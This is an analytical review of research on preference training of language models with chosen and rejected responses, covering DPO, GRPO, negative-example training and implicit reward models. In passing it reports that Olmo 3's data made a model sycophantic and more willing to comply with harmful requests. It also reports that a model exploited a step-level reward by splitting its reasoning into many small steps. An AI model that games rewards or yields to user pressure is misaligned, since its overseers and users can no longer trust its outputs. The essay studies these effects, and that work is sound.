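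The data contained almost nothing that could have taught the student this behaviour directly. Only 4% of the full Olmo 3 preference set consisted of longer conversations. In 11 examples the user corrected a fact, and the chosen response never gave up a correct answer under pressure. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone produced less than half of the increase, so much of the effect came from the contrast with the rejected responses. Those were, if anything, the work of the less sycophantic model, yet training against them made the student worse in a way that could not be seen in any single response.

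The choice of teachers also affects which useful habits a model learns. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions with a search tool, using a preference method that also fine-tunes on the chosen responses. Two pairs of teachers both improved the model's answers but changed two of its habits in opposite directions. With one pair, the share of runs in which the model adapted its search to what it had found rose from 23.6% to 88.9%, but the share in which it checked its information fell from 57.2% to 5.3%. With the other pair, checking rose to 75.9% and adaptive searching fell to 14.7%.

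A third pair of search models, from the ZeroSearch family, lowered the student's F1 score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, by 1.3 points on a set of multi-step questions. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two ZeroSearch models differed mainly in the kind of training tasks they had adapted to, not in general ability. But the drop could be chance, because other models in the same study varied by about 3 points on this test between random seeds.

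If every pair taught the student the same general idea of quality, different pairs should change its parameters in much the same way. Sun and colleagues measured how similar the changes were by the cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.46 for the reasoning pairs and 0.25 for the search pairs. The changes had something in common, which could be quality or a general effect of the training, but most of each change was specific to its pair. Random variation in training would also lower these figures.

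The evidence suggests that a model learns a direction, the average difference between the chosen and rejected responses, more than a list of faults. A list of faults would be of little use when up to a third of the clear-cut rejects are correct, and it wouldn't lead a model from about six bold headings to 81. The rejected responses therefore don't have to be wrong, only worse on average by a large enough gap. Because quality is only part of the average difference, the chosen source must also have no bad habits that the rejected source lacks.

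## Does the model learn the fault or the source's style?

When one model writes every chosen response and another writes every reject, anything that identifies the writer also identifies the label. Suppose the chosen summaries come from a large model that opens each one with a bold heading, and the rejects come from a small model that never does. A student model can then learn to favor the chosen summary in every pair by making bold headings more likely, without learning anything about wrong dates. In the bold-section experiment, DPO readily amplified such a difference.

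### Telling the writers apart

The problem should be worst when the stronger source's response is automatically labeled the winner, without anyone comparing the two responses. *DCRM* (2025) sorts common preference datasets into three types. One type is labeled this way, and in the other two a reward model or another judge picks the winner. When one model writes both responses, its habits should appear about equally often among the winning and losing responses, unless the judge favors some of them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models tend to overvalue length, structured formatting and needless jargon.

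A shortcut that works on every pair can keep the model from learning much about the faults. Suppose every chosen summary has the bold heading and no reject does, while the rejects contain 20 kinds of fault, each in a twentieth of the pairs. In a simple linear model, the weight on the heading grows 20 times as fast as the weight on any one fault. When the margin reaches 4, the heading accounts for 3.81 of it and the fault for 0.19. By then, the pair's weight in the DPO gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.018, so the model learns little more from it. If both summaries in a new pair have the heading and only one has a fault, the model gives the faultless one only a 55% chance of being better.

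Curci and colleagues blamed such shortcuts for their poor results. Length alone was enough to separate chosen from rejected responses in their Qwen and Gemma pairs, but not in their OLMo 2 pairs, so they extracted formatting features, such as bold text and hash marks, from answers to school mathematics problems. A simple classifier could easily separate the two sources by these features alone. But some of the markers may belong to the expected answer format, in which case learning them is part of the task.

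### Seven sources of safety data

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how the source of preference pairs affects safety training. They fine-tuned six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on general and safety data. They then ran DPO on pairs for the same 10,000 safety prompts, changing only where the pairs came from. Finally, they gave each model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the harmfulness of its replies from 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the share of replies rated 5.

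| Chosen response | Rejected response | Who or what set the label | Average attack success | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own best | The model's own worst | Reward model | 14% | 1–29% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | Reward model | 22% | 4–39% |
| Original dataset | Original dataset | People | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best from six small models | Worst from six small models | Reward model | 28% | 3–45% |
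| GPT-4o | The model's own | Source | 54% | 30–66% |
| A larger model | The model's own | Source | 55% | 33–69% |
| Original dataset's chosen response | The model's own | Source | 57% | 31–69% |

The model's own pairs gave the lowest rate for all six models. An experiment with prompts from another safety dataset pointed the same way.

Wang and colleagues looked most closely at two kinds of pairs. The training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps and remained there when GPT-4o's responses were the chosen ones, but it stayed fairly high and declined slowly with the model's own pairs. A DPO loss of 0.01 corresponds to a margin of about 4.6, at which a pair has a fiftieth of its initial weight. Most of the training on GPT-4o pairs therefore cannot have had much effect.

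Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. It separated the GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly, but its scores for chosen and rejected responses overlapped in the model's own pairs. Across the datasets, attack success was lowest when the classifier did moderately well. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model can rely on superficial cues when pairs are too easy to separate, and that pairs which are too hard to separate contain a weak or inconsistent safety signal.

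This explanation fits the results, but the classifier shows only that an easy cue was available. The table suggests that how the pairs were labelled also matters. Average attack success was between 14% and 28% when a reward model or a person chose the winner, and at least 54% when the source decided it. Using responses from 11 models but letting a reward model choose the winner removed about four fifths of the gap between GPT-4o pairs and the model's own pairs. Mixing sources therefore did much less harm than always preferring one of them.

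If the other source's response is always preferred, style perfectly predicts the label, but everything the student writes is also rejected, including its proper refusals, which DPO then makes less likely. Razin and colleagues had already found that preferring one refusal to another can make a model comply more often, and the same could have happened here without any stylistic shortcut. Dropping the pairs where the student's response was already safe would help separate the two explanations. Attack rates from before DPO would also help, since the published results don't show whether the GPT-4o pairs made the models less safe or just failed to make them safer.

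On general tasks, the source of the pairs made no clear difference. Wang and colleagues repeated the training with 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and tested the models on five benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. Each model's average score differed by at most 0.02 between sources, on a scale from 0 to 1. They say in their abstract that data from several models improves general performance, but these figures don't support that.

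Some differences offset each other in the averages. One Mistral model scored 0.50 on a truthfulness test after training on GPT-4o pairs and 0.39 after training on its own pairs. On a broad knowledge test, it scored 0.37 and 0.43 respectively. Multiple-choice tests like these also measure little of what DPO usually changes, such as how well a model writes.

### Removing one shortcut at a time

If differences in style cause the harm, matching the styles should reduce it. Wang and colleagues tried three kinds of matching on pairs that combined the original dataset's chosen responses with the model's own responses. Attack success was 51% in the comparison condition. It was 49% after they equalised the average length of chosen and rejected responses, 60% after they removed formatting marks and stray labels such as "User:", and 53% when they kept only pairs whose responses were equally relevant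 to the prompt.

None of these changes helped much. With 100 test requests, differences of this size could all be due to chance, but a large improvement would have been visible. The controls are also incomplete. Responses can have the same average length across a dataset and still differ within pairs, and vocabulary and tone can still identify the writer. Rerunning the linear classifier on the matched pairs would show how much of the difference between the sources remained.

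How strongly preference labels favour a feature is a poor guide to how much DPO will amplify it. *BA-DPO* (2026) found that the labels in MultiPref, a set of human preferences, favoured longer responses and responses with markdown about equally, each with odds of roughly 2.7 to 1. But DPO made answers 96 tokens longer while changing the use of markdown by less than the variation between training runs.

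A length penalty then shortened the answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with markdown to 70%, above the level after ordinary DPO. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes the same shift from one bias to another in reward models and adds that length can carry real information. It cites earlier work in which balancing the lengths made a reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

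### Predicting what Olmo 3's data would teach

Researchers can look for the differences that a model represents instead of guessing which shortcuts matter. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues did this for Olmo 3's preference data in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026). They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a language model's internal activity as a small number of features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a refusal or a discussion of religion.

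Features that tend to be active together form a group. For each pair $i$ and each group $m$, the method computes

$$u_{i,m} = \frac{1}{|R_m|} \sum_{g \in R_m} \left( \mathbf{1}[c_{i,g} > \tau] - \mathbf{1}[r_{i,g} > \tau] \right)$$

where $R_m$ is the set of features in the group, and $c_{i,g}$ and $r_{i,g}$ are the shares of the chosen and rejected response on which feature $g$ is active. The threshold $\tau$ is 1%, and each bracketed condition counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. If a group has four features, of which two pass the threshold only in the chosen response, one only in the reject and one in both, the score is (2 − 1)/4, or 0.25.

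The method also sorts the pairs into 512 clusters by the concepts in their two responses, ignoring which response was chosen. For each cluster, it subtracts a group's average score outside the cluster from its average inside. This removes differences found across the whole dataset, such as chosen responses being longer, and shows where the labels favour a concept unusually strongly. A second version starts from the prompts and looks for concepts the labels favour on particular kinds of request.

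To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Olmo 3's data and compared its responses before and after DPO. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed. The version that starts from prompts accounted for 58%, partly because many of its clusters contained only about 0.1% of the data.

The predictions use only the concepts that are more common in chosen responses, with no information about whether an answer is right. Their success supports the idea that a model learns the average difference between its chosen and rejected responses. It is weaker evidence that the model learns nothing about faults, because a correlation across broad concepts would barely change if the model got better at avoiding wrong dates. The autoencoder may also have no feature for a wrong date.

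Formatting provides a more direct test. DPO made the model use more bold text, emoji, horizontal rules, tables and em dashes. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent this, for example by leaving the relevant tokens out of the training loss. The best methods returned formatting to roughly its level before DPO, with little loss of accuracy on reasoning tests. So the model had learned both style and something useful, and most of the useful part did not depend on the formatting. Targeting one kind of formatting usually also reduced the others, which suggests that the model treats them partly as a single style.

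Other surface habits were harder to remove. In response to 100 prompts about sensitive topics, the model produced 37 broken links before DPO and 412 afterwards. Removing 9,732 pairs with links in the chosen response only lowered the number to 354. Goodfire, which sells a tool based on this research, concludes in *Predictive Data Debugging* that the model learned what helpfulness looks like instead of how to help.

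### Pairs that reward compliance

The same analysis predicted that Olmo 3's data would weaken refusals. In some pairs, the prompt presents a harmful request as part of a story, the chosen response complies and the rejected response refuses. After DPO, models complied with more harmful requests. Ai2 (2026), the institute that developed Olmo 3, says these pairs account for part of the change.

Bhalla and colleagues tried three ways of correcting the data's effect, one of which was to drop the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response expressed refusal most strongly relative to the chosen response. They measured refusal by comparing the model's internal activity on each response with the average difference between its activity on harmful and harmless prompts.

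Another method keeps all the pairs but adds $\lambda(s^+ - s^-)$ to the margin in the loss, where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the refusal scores of the chosen and rejected responses and $\lambda$ is negative. If $\lambda$ is −2 and the rejected response scores one unit higher for refusal, the pair starts with a margin of 2 instead of 0, so its weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12. If the chosen response scores one unit higher, the weight rises to 0.88. The model therefore learns less from pairs that penalize refusals and more from pairs that reward them.

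The third method, activation steering, which is not in the table, shifts the model's internal activity by a multiple of the same average difference while the model trains on a small share of the pairs. In all four models tested, harmful responses remained more common with this method than with adjusting the margins.

In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of harmful responses on safety tests, and the second is the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered. The 70-billion-parameter model used Tülu 3's preference data, and the other three used Olmo 3's.

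| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | 5% of pairs dropped | Margins adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 / 88.8 | 21.7 / 98.8 | 15.6 / 96.0 | 4.0 / 84.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0 / 89.6 | 13.2 / 98.0 | 5.8 / 93.2 | 1.4 / 80.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0 / 90.0 | 14.3 / 100.0 | 5.1 / 97.6 | 3.4 / 96.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4 / 88.4 | 19.7 / 97.6 | 5.0 / 94.0 | 0.3 / 85.6 |

Ordinary DPO made every model more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, as we would expect if the models had learned a general preference for compliance. Adjusting the margins reduced harmful responses the most, but three of the four models then refused more harmless requests than before DPO.

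With pairs dropped, all four models were at least as safe after DPO as before it, and they answered more harmless requests. This suggests that the remaining data helped them distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and did not just make them more or less willing to comply. For the smaller models, these figures come from the best of several settings, so they may slightly overstate the improvement.

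Removing the pairs that directly teach a behaviour doesn't always stop the model from learning it. One cluster rewarded an odd genre of crude fan fiction. On a scale of how closely responses followed the genre's conventions, the model scored 3.26 before DPO, 3.87 after DPO on all the pairs, and 3.91 after DPO without that cluster. Other pairs in which a story was preferred to a refusal may have had the same effect.

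Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, an earlier study of OLMo 2, provides evidence about both labels and sources. It examined harmful requests that came with an instruction about form, such as a word limit. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model became much more likely to comply with these requests, but still refused them without the instruction. The researchers compared the average change in the model's internal activity with the difference between the chosen and rejected response in each training pair, then ranked the pairs by similarity. Retraining without the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs cut harmful compliance by 63%, and swapping their labels instead cut it by 78%.

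Twenty models wrote the responses, and removing the data from the worst four cut harmful compliance by 84%. The source clearly mattered, but the pairs at the top of the ranking also had an obvious fault in their content, because the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused. These results can be explained without assuming that the student recognised the four models by their style.

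### Why code gained and safety lost

In Cai and colleagues' experiments, training on pairs of responses from different models improved programming, even though the sources should have been easy to tell apart. The student had first been trained on GPT-4o's programs, so its own mistakes were probably the rejected responses closest in style to the chosen ones, yet they worked worse than smaller models' mistakes. If a difference in style were enough to ruin training, the student's own mistakes should have worked better.

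One difference is that tests had confirmed which programs worked, so preferring GPT-4o's program never meant rejecting a working one, whereas the safety experiment always preferred GPT-4o's response, even if the student's was just as safe. Another difference is that bold headings or longer answers can't make a faulty program pass its tests, whereas whether a model refuses can depend on its general willingness to comply, which training on many unrelated pairs may change as a side effect.

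The same training run can improve accuracy and increase harmful responses. DPO raised Olmo 3 7B's average accuracy on 17 tests, mostly of mathematics and reasoning, from 54.1% to 62.9%, while its rate of harmful responses rose from 12.0% to 13.2%. For Tülu 3 70B, accuracy rose from 50.7% to 62.3% and harmful responses from 7.4% to 19.7%. The results in mathematics and safety are therefore compatible, because the same average difference between chosen and rejected responses can improve performance on one task and worsen it on another.

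Refusal is in some ways like a surface feature. It often begins with a stock phrase, and a single direction measured in the model's activity was enough to find many of the harmful pairs. But Wang and colleagues' best results did not come from teaching the phrase. Models trained on their own pairs gave replies without a stock refusal phrase 54% of the time on average, yet only 14% of their replies received the top rating for harm. Some of the other replies without a stock phrase were probably mildly harmful, but many must have been safe.

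After the students were trained on GPT-4o pairs, 77% of their replies had no stock refusal phrase. Copying GPT-4o's way of refusing would have made them safer, but whatever they used to separate the pairs was not a reliable habit of refusing.

Researchers could test whether style was responsible by having one model rewrite both responses in every GPT-4o pair, keeping their content but removing the differences in wording, length and format. They could then train one student with labels set by source and another with labels set by a safety judge. If attack success stayed near 54% for the student trained on source labels but fell for the other, the labels would be the more likely cause. If it fell for both, GPT-4o's style was probably the cause.

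## Do negative examples set a target or only hold the model back?

Lowering the probability of a wrong date in a summary makes other outputs more likely without identifying the right date. Training against bad responses therefore also affects what the model writes instead, and researchers have explained this effect in several ways. The penalties could act as an implicit target that steers the model towards particular better responses. They could be a form of regularisation that stops the model from fitting the chosen responses too closely. Or they could preserve exploration by keeping the model from settling too soon on one kind of answer.

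### Training on wrong answers alone

The simplest test is to train the model without good examples. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program checks its answers.

Two standard methods served as baselines. PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes tokens more probable if they turned out better than a second network predicted and less probable if they turned out worse, and limits the size of each update. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) needs no second network because it compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same problem.

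Zhu and colleagues had models write eight answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems. They trained one version of a model only on the correct answers, making them more probable, and another only on the wrong answers, making them less probable. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B as pass@k, the percentage of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
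|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, a model trained only on wrong answers scored within a point of one trained with PPO when given a single attempt, and it could still solve as many problems within 256 attempts as it could before training. A model trained only on correct answers could no longer solve some problems it had been able to solve before. The AIME results are weaker evidence because that competition has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is just two problems.

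A second model, Qwen3-4B, can reason at length in a "thinking" mode, which the researchers turned off. Training that penalised wrong answers raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0, almost the 94.5 it scores with thinking on. Training on correct answers brought no improvement. Penalising mistakes was enough to bring out an ability the model already had.

Both models come from the Qwen family, which is known for being strong at mathematics. Performance also declined when training on wrong answers alone continued for hundreds of steps, though not in the version that gave correct answers a small weight.

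### Where the right answers come from

Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to the model's prior, the probabilities it already gives to the alternatives. In one of their example problems, Alice starts with 3 apples, buys 2 and gives 1 away, and the model must work out how many she has. Suppose the model rates 5 most probable and the correct answer, 4, second. If it writes 5 and training penalises that token, 4 gains the most probability, as the most probable alternative does in unlikelihood training.

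If 6 had been the model's second most likely answer, it would have gained the most probability. But the model would then write 6 more often, and the checker would mark that wrong too. Repeated rounds can therefore reach the right answer by elimination, but training on a fixed list of rejected responses can't.

Sampling also determines which tokens get penalised. A token with probability $p$ gets a downward push of $1-p$ when the model writes it in a wrong answer. The model writes it a fraction $p$ of the time, so the average push is proportional to $p(1-p)$. The average push is therefore tiny for gibberish, which the model almost never writes, and for near-certain tokens such as routine grammar. But DPO on fixed pairs trains the model against gibberish whenever the dataset contains it.

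Training on correct answers and training on wrong ones have, in principle, the same goal. The probabilities of all possible answers to a problem sum to one, so

$$\sum_{\text{wrong } y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 1 - \sum_{\text{right } y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Lowering the total probability of wrong answers raises the total probability of right answers by the same amount. If training could average over every possible answer, rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones would therefore produce identical gradients. The results differ because training uses only a few samples per problem, and because of details such as limits on each update. Rewarding a sampled solution favours it over equally good solutions that the model didn't write, and this continues even when every answer is right. Penalising mistakes doesn't favour any particular right solution, and it stops when there are no mistakes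 left.

Zhu and colleagues' measurements fit this account. The model's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, stayed close to its original level when they penalised wrong answers and fell quickly when they rewarded right ones. So wrong answers do set a target here, but it is broad and includes any answer the checker accepts. The model's prior determines which acceptable answer it gives.

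Removing wrong answers is a slow way to teach a model the right answer when it rarely gives that answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a factual question with a probability of 0.005. Completely removing a wrong answer that has a probability of 0.2 raises this only to 0.00625, if the remaining answers share the gain in proportion to their probabilities. A step of size one in favour of the right answer could raise it from 0.005 to about 0.014.

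*Beyond Reasoning* used GRPO to improve factual recall, and rare correct answers mattered a great deal. Training only on questions that the model had failed in all 128 earlier attempts produced about 83% of the gain from the full dataset. The model occasionally answered some of them correctly during training, and GRPO reinforced those answers. Wrong answers probably helped as well. On one set of questions, a Llama model's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 36.7% with repeated fine-tuning on its own correct answers, and to 46.4% with GRPO, which also uses wrong answers. However, the two methods differ in other ways too, and the study did not test training on wrong answers alone.

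### Correct steps inside wrong answers

A wrong answer can contain a lot of correct reasoning. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that when the reward depends only on the outcome, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit. *EP-GRPO* (2026) measured the consequences on 500 mathematics problems by having a language model judge each step without seeing whether the final answer was right. In wrong answers, 51.5% of the steps were correct but penalized, while in right answers, 6.6% were wrong but rewarded.

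This does less damage than the first figure suggests, because the same steps also appear in right answers. Suppose half of 100 answers begin with a useful step, and 30 of those 50 succeed, compared with 20 of the other 50. After subtracting the average reward of 0.5, the useful step gets 30 rewards of 0.5 and 20 penalties of 0.5, a net gain of 5. With only eight answers per problem, though, chance could easily turn that gain into a loss.

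*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines how a single GRPO update changes the probability of correct answers. For some problems, that probability barely rose or even fell, a form of likelihood displacement. This happened most when the wrong answers were nearly right. In one example, the model had to count the odd primes below 30. The wrong answer listed the primes correctly, then dropped 29 and counted 8 instead of 9. The tokens whose penalties most held down the probability of the correct answers included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which had nothing to do with the mistake.

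Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model only on right answers, with no penalties for wrong ones, gave an average score of 39.8 on five benchmarks, compared with 41.1 for GRPO. Weakening the penalty only on the harmful tokens gave 41.9, but most of the gain over GRPO came from one extra AIME problem. The same change added between 0.9 and 2.4 points in four other comparisons. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) found a related problem in models that use search tools. Its theory predicts that wrong answers do most harm when they resemble right ones or when the model assigns them low probability.

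A more direct remedy is to find the mistake. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, used a separate model to score each step and treated the first low-scoring step as the first error. Of 3,000 wrong answers, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. Their method gives partial credit to the text before the error, so the penalty falls mainly on what comes after. Compared with GRPO, it raised the average score on eight benchmarks for three models, from 33.7 to 35.4, from 36.6 to 38.0 and from 42.9 to 44.8.

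At first, the model exploited this reward by splitting its reasoning into many small steps, so that more of the text counted as correct. Liu and colleagues reduced this by withholding credit from the last part of the correct text. Their results suggest that a model learns more from a wrong answer when the training signal shows where the error is, but the error's location came from the scoring model, not from the label marking the answer wrong.

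### Endpoint probing

When a model trains on good and bad examples together, you can't tell from its final behaviour which of them produced it. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) introduces endpoint probing, a method for separating their effects.

They first train the model to the end and collect its responses to prompts it has not trained on. These responses are the endpoints. They then return to checkpoints saved during training and calculate two gradients at each one. The endpoint gradient $\nabla L_{\text{end}}$ comes from a loss that falls as the final responses become more probable. The other gradient, $\nabla L$, comes from the training loss, or from just its positive or negative part. The probing score is their inner product:

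$$\delta = \langle \nabla L_{\text{end}}, \nabla L \rangle$$

If the score $\delta$ is positive, a small step on that part of the loss moves the model towards its eventual responses, and if it is negative, away from them. Because gradients add, the scores of the two parts sum to the score of the full loss. For example, if the endpoint gradient is (2, 1), the positive part's gradient is (3, −1) and the negative part's is (−2, 1), the parts have scores of 5 and −3, and the full loss has a score of 2. When the researchers took single gradient steps, the scores closely matched the resulting changes in probability.

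Unlearning trains a model to forget private or harmful information. Lowering the log-probability of unwanted text can ruin the model, because the log-probability can fall without limit. Negative preference optimization (NPO), a variant of DPO that uses only rejected responses, weakens this downward push as the text becomes less probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the push falls to about a tenth of its starting strength when the log-probability has dropped by 30.

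NPO's scores were positive at the checkpoints for both Llama models tested, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence of a stable implicit target. Such a target was likely from the outset, since only the penalties were moving the model. The probe also shows that the penalties led to it fairly directly. In the larger model, the two gradients became less aligned during training, so the target may not last.

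### Different roles in DPO, PPO and GRPO

Wang and colleagues used DPO to train models on UltraFeedback. On unseen prompts from the same dataset, the chosen responses moved the model towards its final answers, while the rejected ones did not move it towards any clear target. On prompts from another dataset of requests for help, the chosen responses at first moved the model towards its final answers and the rejected ones moved it away. These effects later reversed, between steps 120 and 150 for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

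The late effect may not mean that negative examples set a target in any strong sense. Squeezing could also explain it, because pushing down an unlikely response moves probability towards the model's most likely output, and the endpoints were the final model's greedy responses. The swap also appeared when the researchers sampled the endpoints at random, but sampled responses tend to be probable too. However, squeezing alone wouldn't explain why the effect was missing on familiar prompts.

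Wang and colleagues also tried leaving out the rejected responses early in training, or the chosen ones late in training, when each was moving the model away from the final answers. Both changes lowered the model's win rate. They conclude that the opposing part acts as useful regularisation. The experiment shows that moving away from the final answers can help, but not that regularisation is the reason.

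In PPO and GRPO, the rewarded text consistently moved the model towards its final responses and the penalised text moved it away. In PPO, the two effects nearly cancelled out. The GRPO pattern held across function calling, customer service and mathematics. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalties keep the model exploring. The probe measures direction, not variety, so their explanation is an inference, but it fits the entropy results from training on wrong answers alone.

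The difference between these methods and DPO seems to depend more on the source of the feedback than on whether the model learns from its own samples. When the researchers ran DPO on fresh pairs from the current model, the roles still swapped. When a student model learned from a teacher's probabilities for the student's own text, the penalties moved it towards its final responses throughout training.

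### Changing the penalty during training

Wang and colleagues used these findings to design a version of DPO that begins with more weight on the chosen responses and gradually shifts it to the rejected ones. After ordinary DPO, the Qwen model beat its pre-DPO version in 72.1% of comparisons. Several schedules for shifting the weight raised that win rate to between 83.6% and 87.9%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate rose from 67.1% to between 69.5% and 77.5%.

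These are large gains, but the win rates are not corrected for length. The schedule selected for Qwen used only chosen responses until step 100 and only rejected ones from step 200, which seems to conflict with the finding that leaving out either part at about those stages does harm. A gradual change may work better than an abrupt one, or the gains may have little to do with the roles the probe identified.

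The adjusted versions of PPO and GRPO also scored higher than the originals, but these results support the explanation even less. In function calling, the selected schedule never weakened the penalties by more than 0.1%, which can hardly have made a difference. For mathematics, the researchers weakened the penalties by 10%, and for customer service they strengthened them as the model improved.

### Are negative signals structurally better?

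Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that training should focus on what people reject instead of what they prefer. Cheng claims that preferences depend on context and can't be fully specified, so models trained on them learn surface features such as agreeing with the user. Errors, in this account, are discrete and finite and can be checked one at a time, so a growing list of prohibitions would narrow the possible responses until nearly all that remained were acceptable.

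The argument starts from the success of training with negative examples, but that success is narrower than Cheng suggests. Zhu and colleagues got good results from wrong answers alone, in short runs with models that were already strong at math. Results were generally better when they also gave right answers a little weight. NPO succeeds at removing information, which is different from teaching a model to do something well. KTO, which Cheng also cites, uses desirable responses as well as undesirable ones.

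Many factual errors are wrong in any context, but whether a response is wrong can depend on the prompt. The zero-floor function, for example, is wrong under one prompt and right under another. Errors can also be hard to separate from correct work. A checker can reject a whole solution in which half the steps are correct, and Liu and colleagues needed another model to find the mistake.

There are too many possible errors to list. If Alice has exactly 4 apples, every other number is wrong. A short rule such as "do not fabricate citations" avoids listing every bad response, but the model must then recognise fabrication in cases it has never seen. The dispute is over whether rejected responses can teach it to do so.

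Negative examples would make a model converge on acceptable responses if each prohibition permanently removed a set of bad ones. But training doesn't remove any responses, and making one bad response less likely can make another more likely. In Li and colleagues' chatbot experiments, penalising copied phrases sometimes increased repetition within replies. Zhu and colleagues' models eventually got worse when trained with penalties alone, although they should have improved steadily if they were converging. Even a complete set of prohibitions might allow poor answers, such as an empty reply, which fabricates no citations and reveals no secrets.

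Cheng is right that preference data can teach a model to give in to users, as Olmo 3's data did. But people who dislike being contradicted can mark a correct answer as wrong as easily as they can rank it second. Cheng's main example of a better approach is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, then trains on the revised answers, which are positive examples.

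Cheng predicts that more capable models will write shorter, denser answers because they know more about what to leave out. A model could also learn to write this way by imitating concise answers, so confirming the prediction would not show that knowing what to leave out was the cause.

When a checker divides all answers into right and wrong, making wrong answers rarer is the same goal as making right ones more common. The advantage that Zhu and colleagues found therefore comes from how training samples answers, not from a deeper difference between knowing what is wrong and knowing what is right.

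Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive examples, and proposes using prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency. This proposal is more plausible where a reliable checker exists and the model already gives good answers fairly often. On some factual questions, though, the model almost never produces the right answer, and it would have to rule out a great many wrong ones first.

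## Can a model trained against bad responses detect them?

Training a model against bad responses could teach it to rank new ones correctly, to detect them, or to do neither. Most of the evidence is about ranking, because anyone can use a DPO-trained model to score responses.

### Scoring with a DPO-trained model

Researchers usually score each response by its implicit reward and rank the higher-scoring one first. *RewardBench* (2024) evaluated DPO-trained models this way alongside ordinary reward models.

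*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the log-probabilities directly, without a reference model. Most of the preference-tuned models tested ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly. On one dataset, four 7-billion-parameter models ranked only 40% to 42% correctly, or 53% to 54% after correcting for length. The paper calculates that a model that optimised its training goal perfectly, at a typical $\beta$, would have reached 93% to 99% without the length correction.

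The main obstacle is that the reference model may already favour the rejected response. Suppose it does so by 8 in log-probability, as in the earlier example with $\beta = 0.1$. To reverse the order, the margin must exceed 0.8, which means a loss below 0.37. If the reference model already had the order right, any loss below the starting value of 0.69 would preserve it. Long responses can differ by 50, and the loss then has to fall below 0.007. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely reverses a wrong order.

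They prefer this measure because a model's output depends on its probabilities, not on how training changed them. But the implicit reward is a fairer measure of what rejected responses teach. A good answer can be improbable just because it is long, and the implicit reward factors out the probability the model assigned to the answer before training.

The implicit reward of a DPO-trained model doesn't always rank responses well. In *RMGAP* (2026), a Tülu 3 model trained with DPO ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 70.0% for a strong reward model. However, that test measures whether a scorer can follow many different preferences, not whether it detects faults.

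### The same pairs, two kinds of reward model

DPO produces an implicit reward model, while ordinary reward models, which have an extra layer for the score, are called explicit. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds on the same preference data, using three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons. On pairs from other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%, though the implicit model's accuracy was only 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 at worst.

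The difference between the scorers also affected later training. Lin and colleagues used each scorer to label new pairs for two more rounds of DPO. A small Gemma model's length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose from 10.1 to 13.9 with the explicit scorer and to 11.1 with the implicit one.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue that implicit reward models do worse than explicit ones because they depend more on the particular tokens in a response and less on its meaning.

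To illustrate their argument with one-word answers, suppose the training pairs prefer "yes" to "no" and the network's internal representations stay fixed. A DPO step raises the logit of "yes", lowers that of "no", and leaves every other logit unchanged. The log-probabilities of "sure" and "never" still change, because the probabilities must sum to one, but by the same amount. The two words had equal implicit rewards before training and still do afterwards, so the model can do no better than chance at picking the better one.

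In an explicit reward model, a training step changes the score of a new response $\bar{y}$ by an amount proportional to

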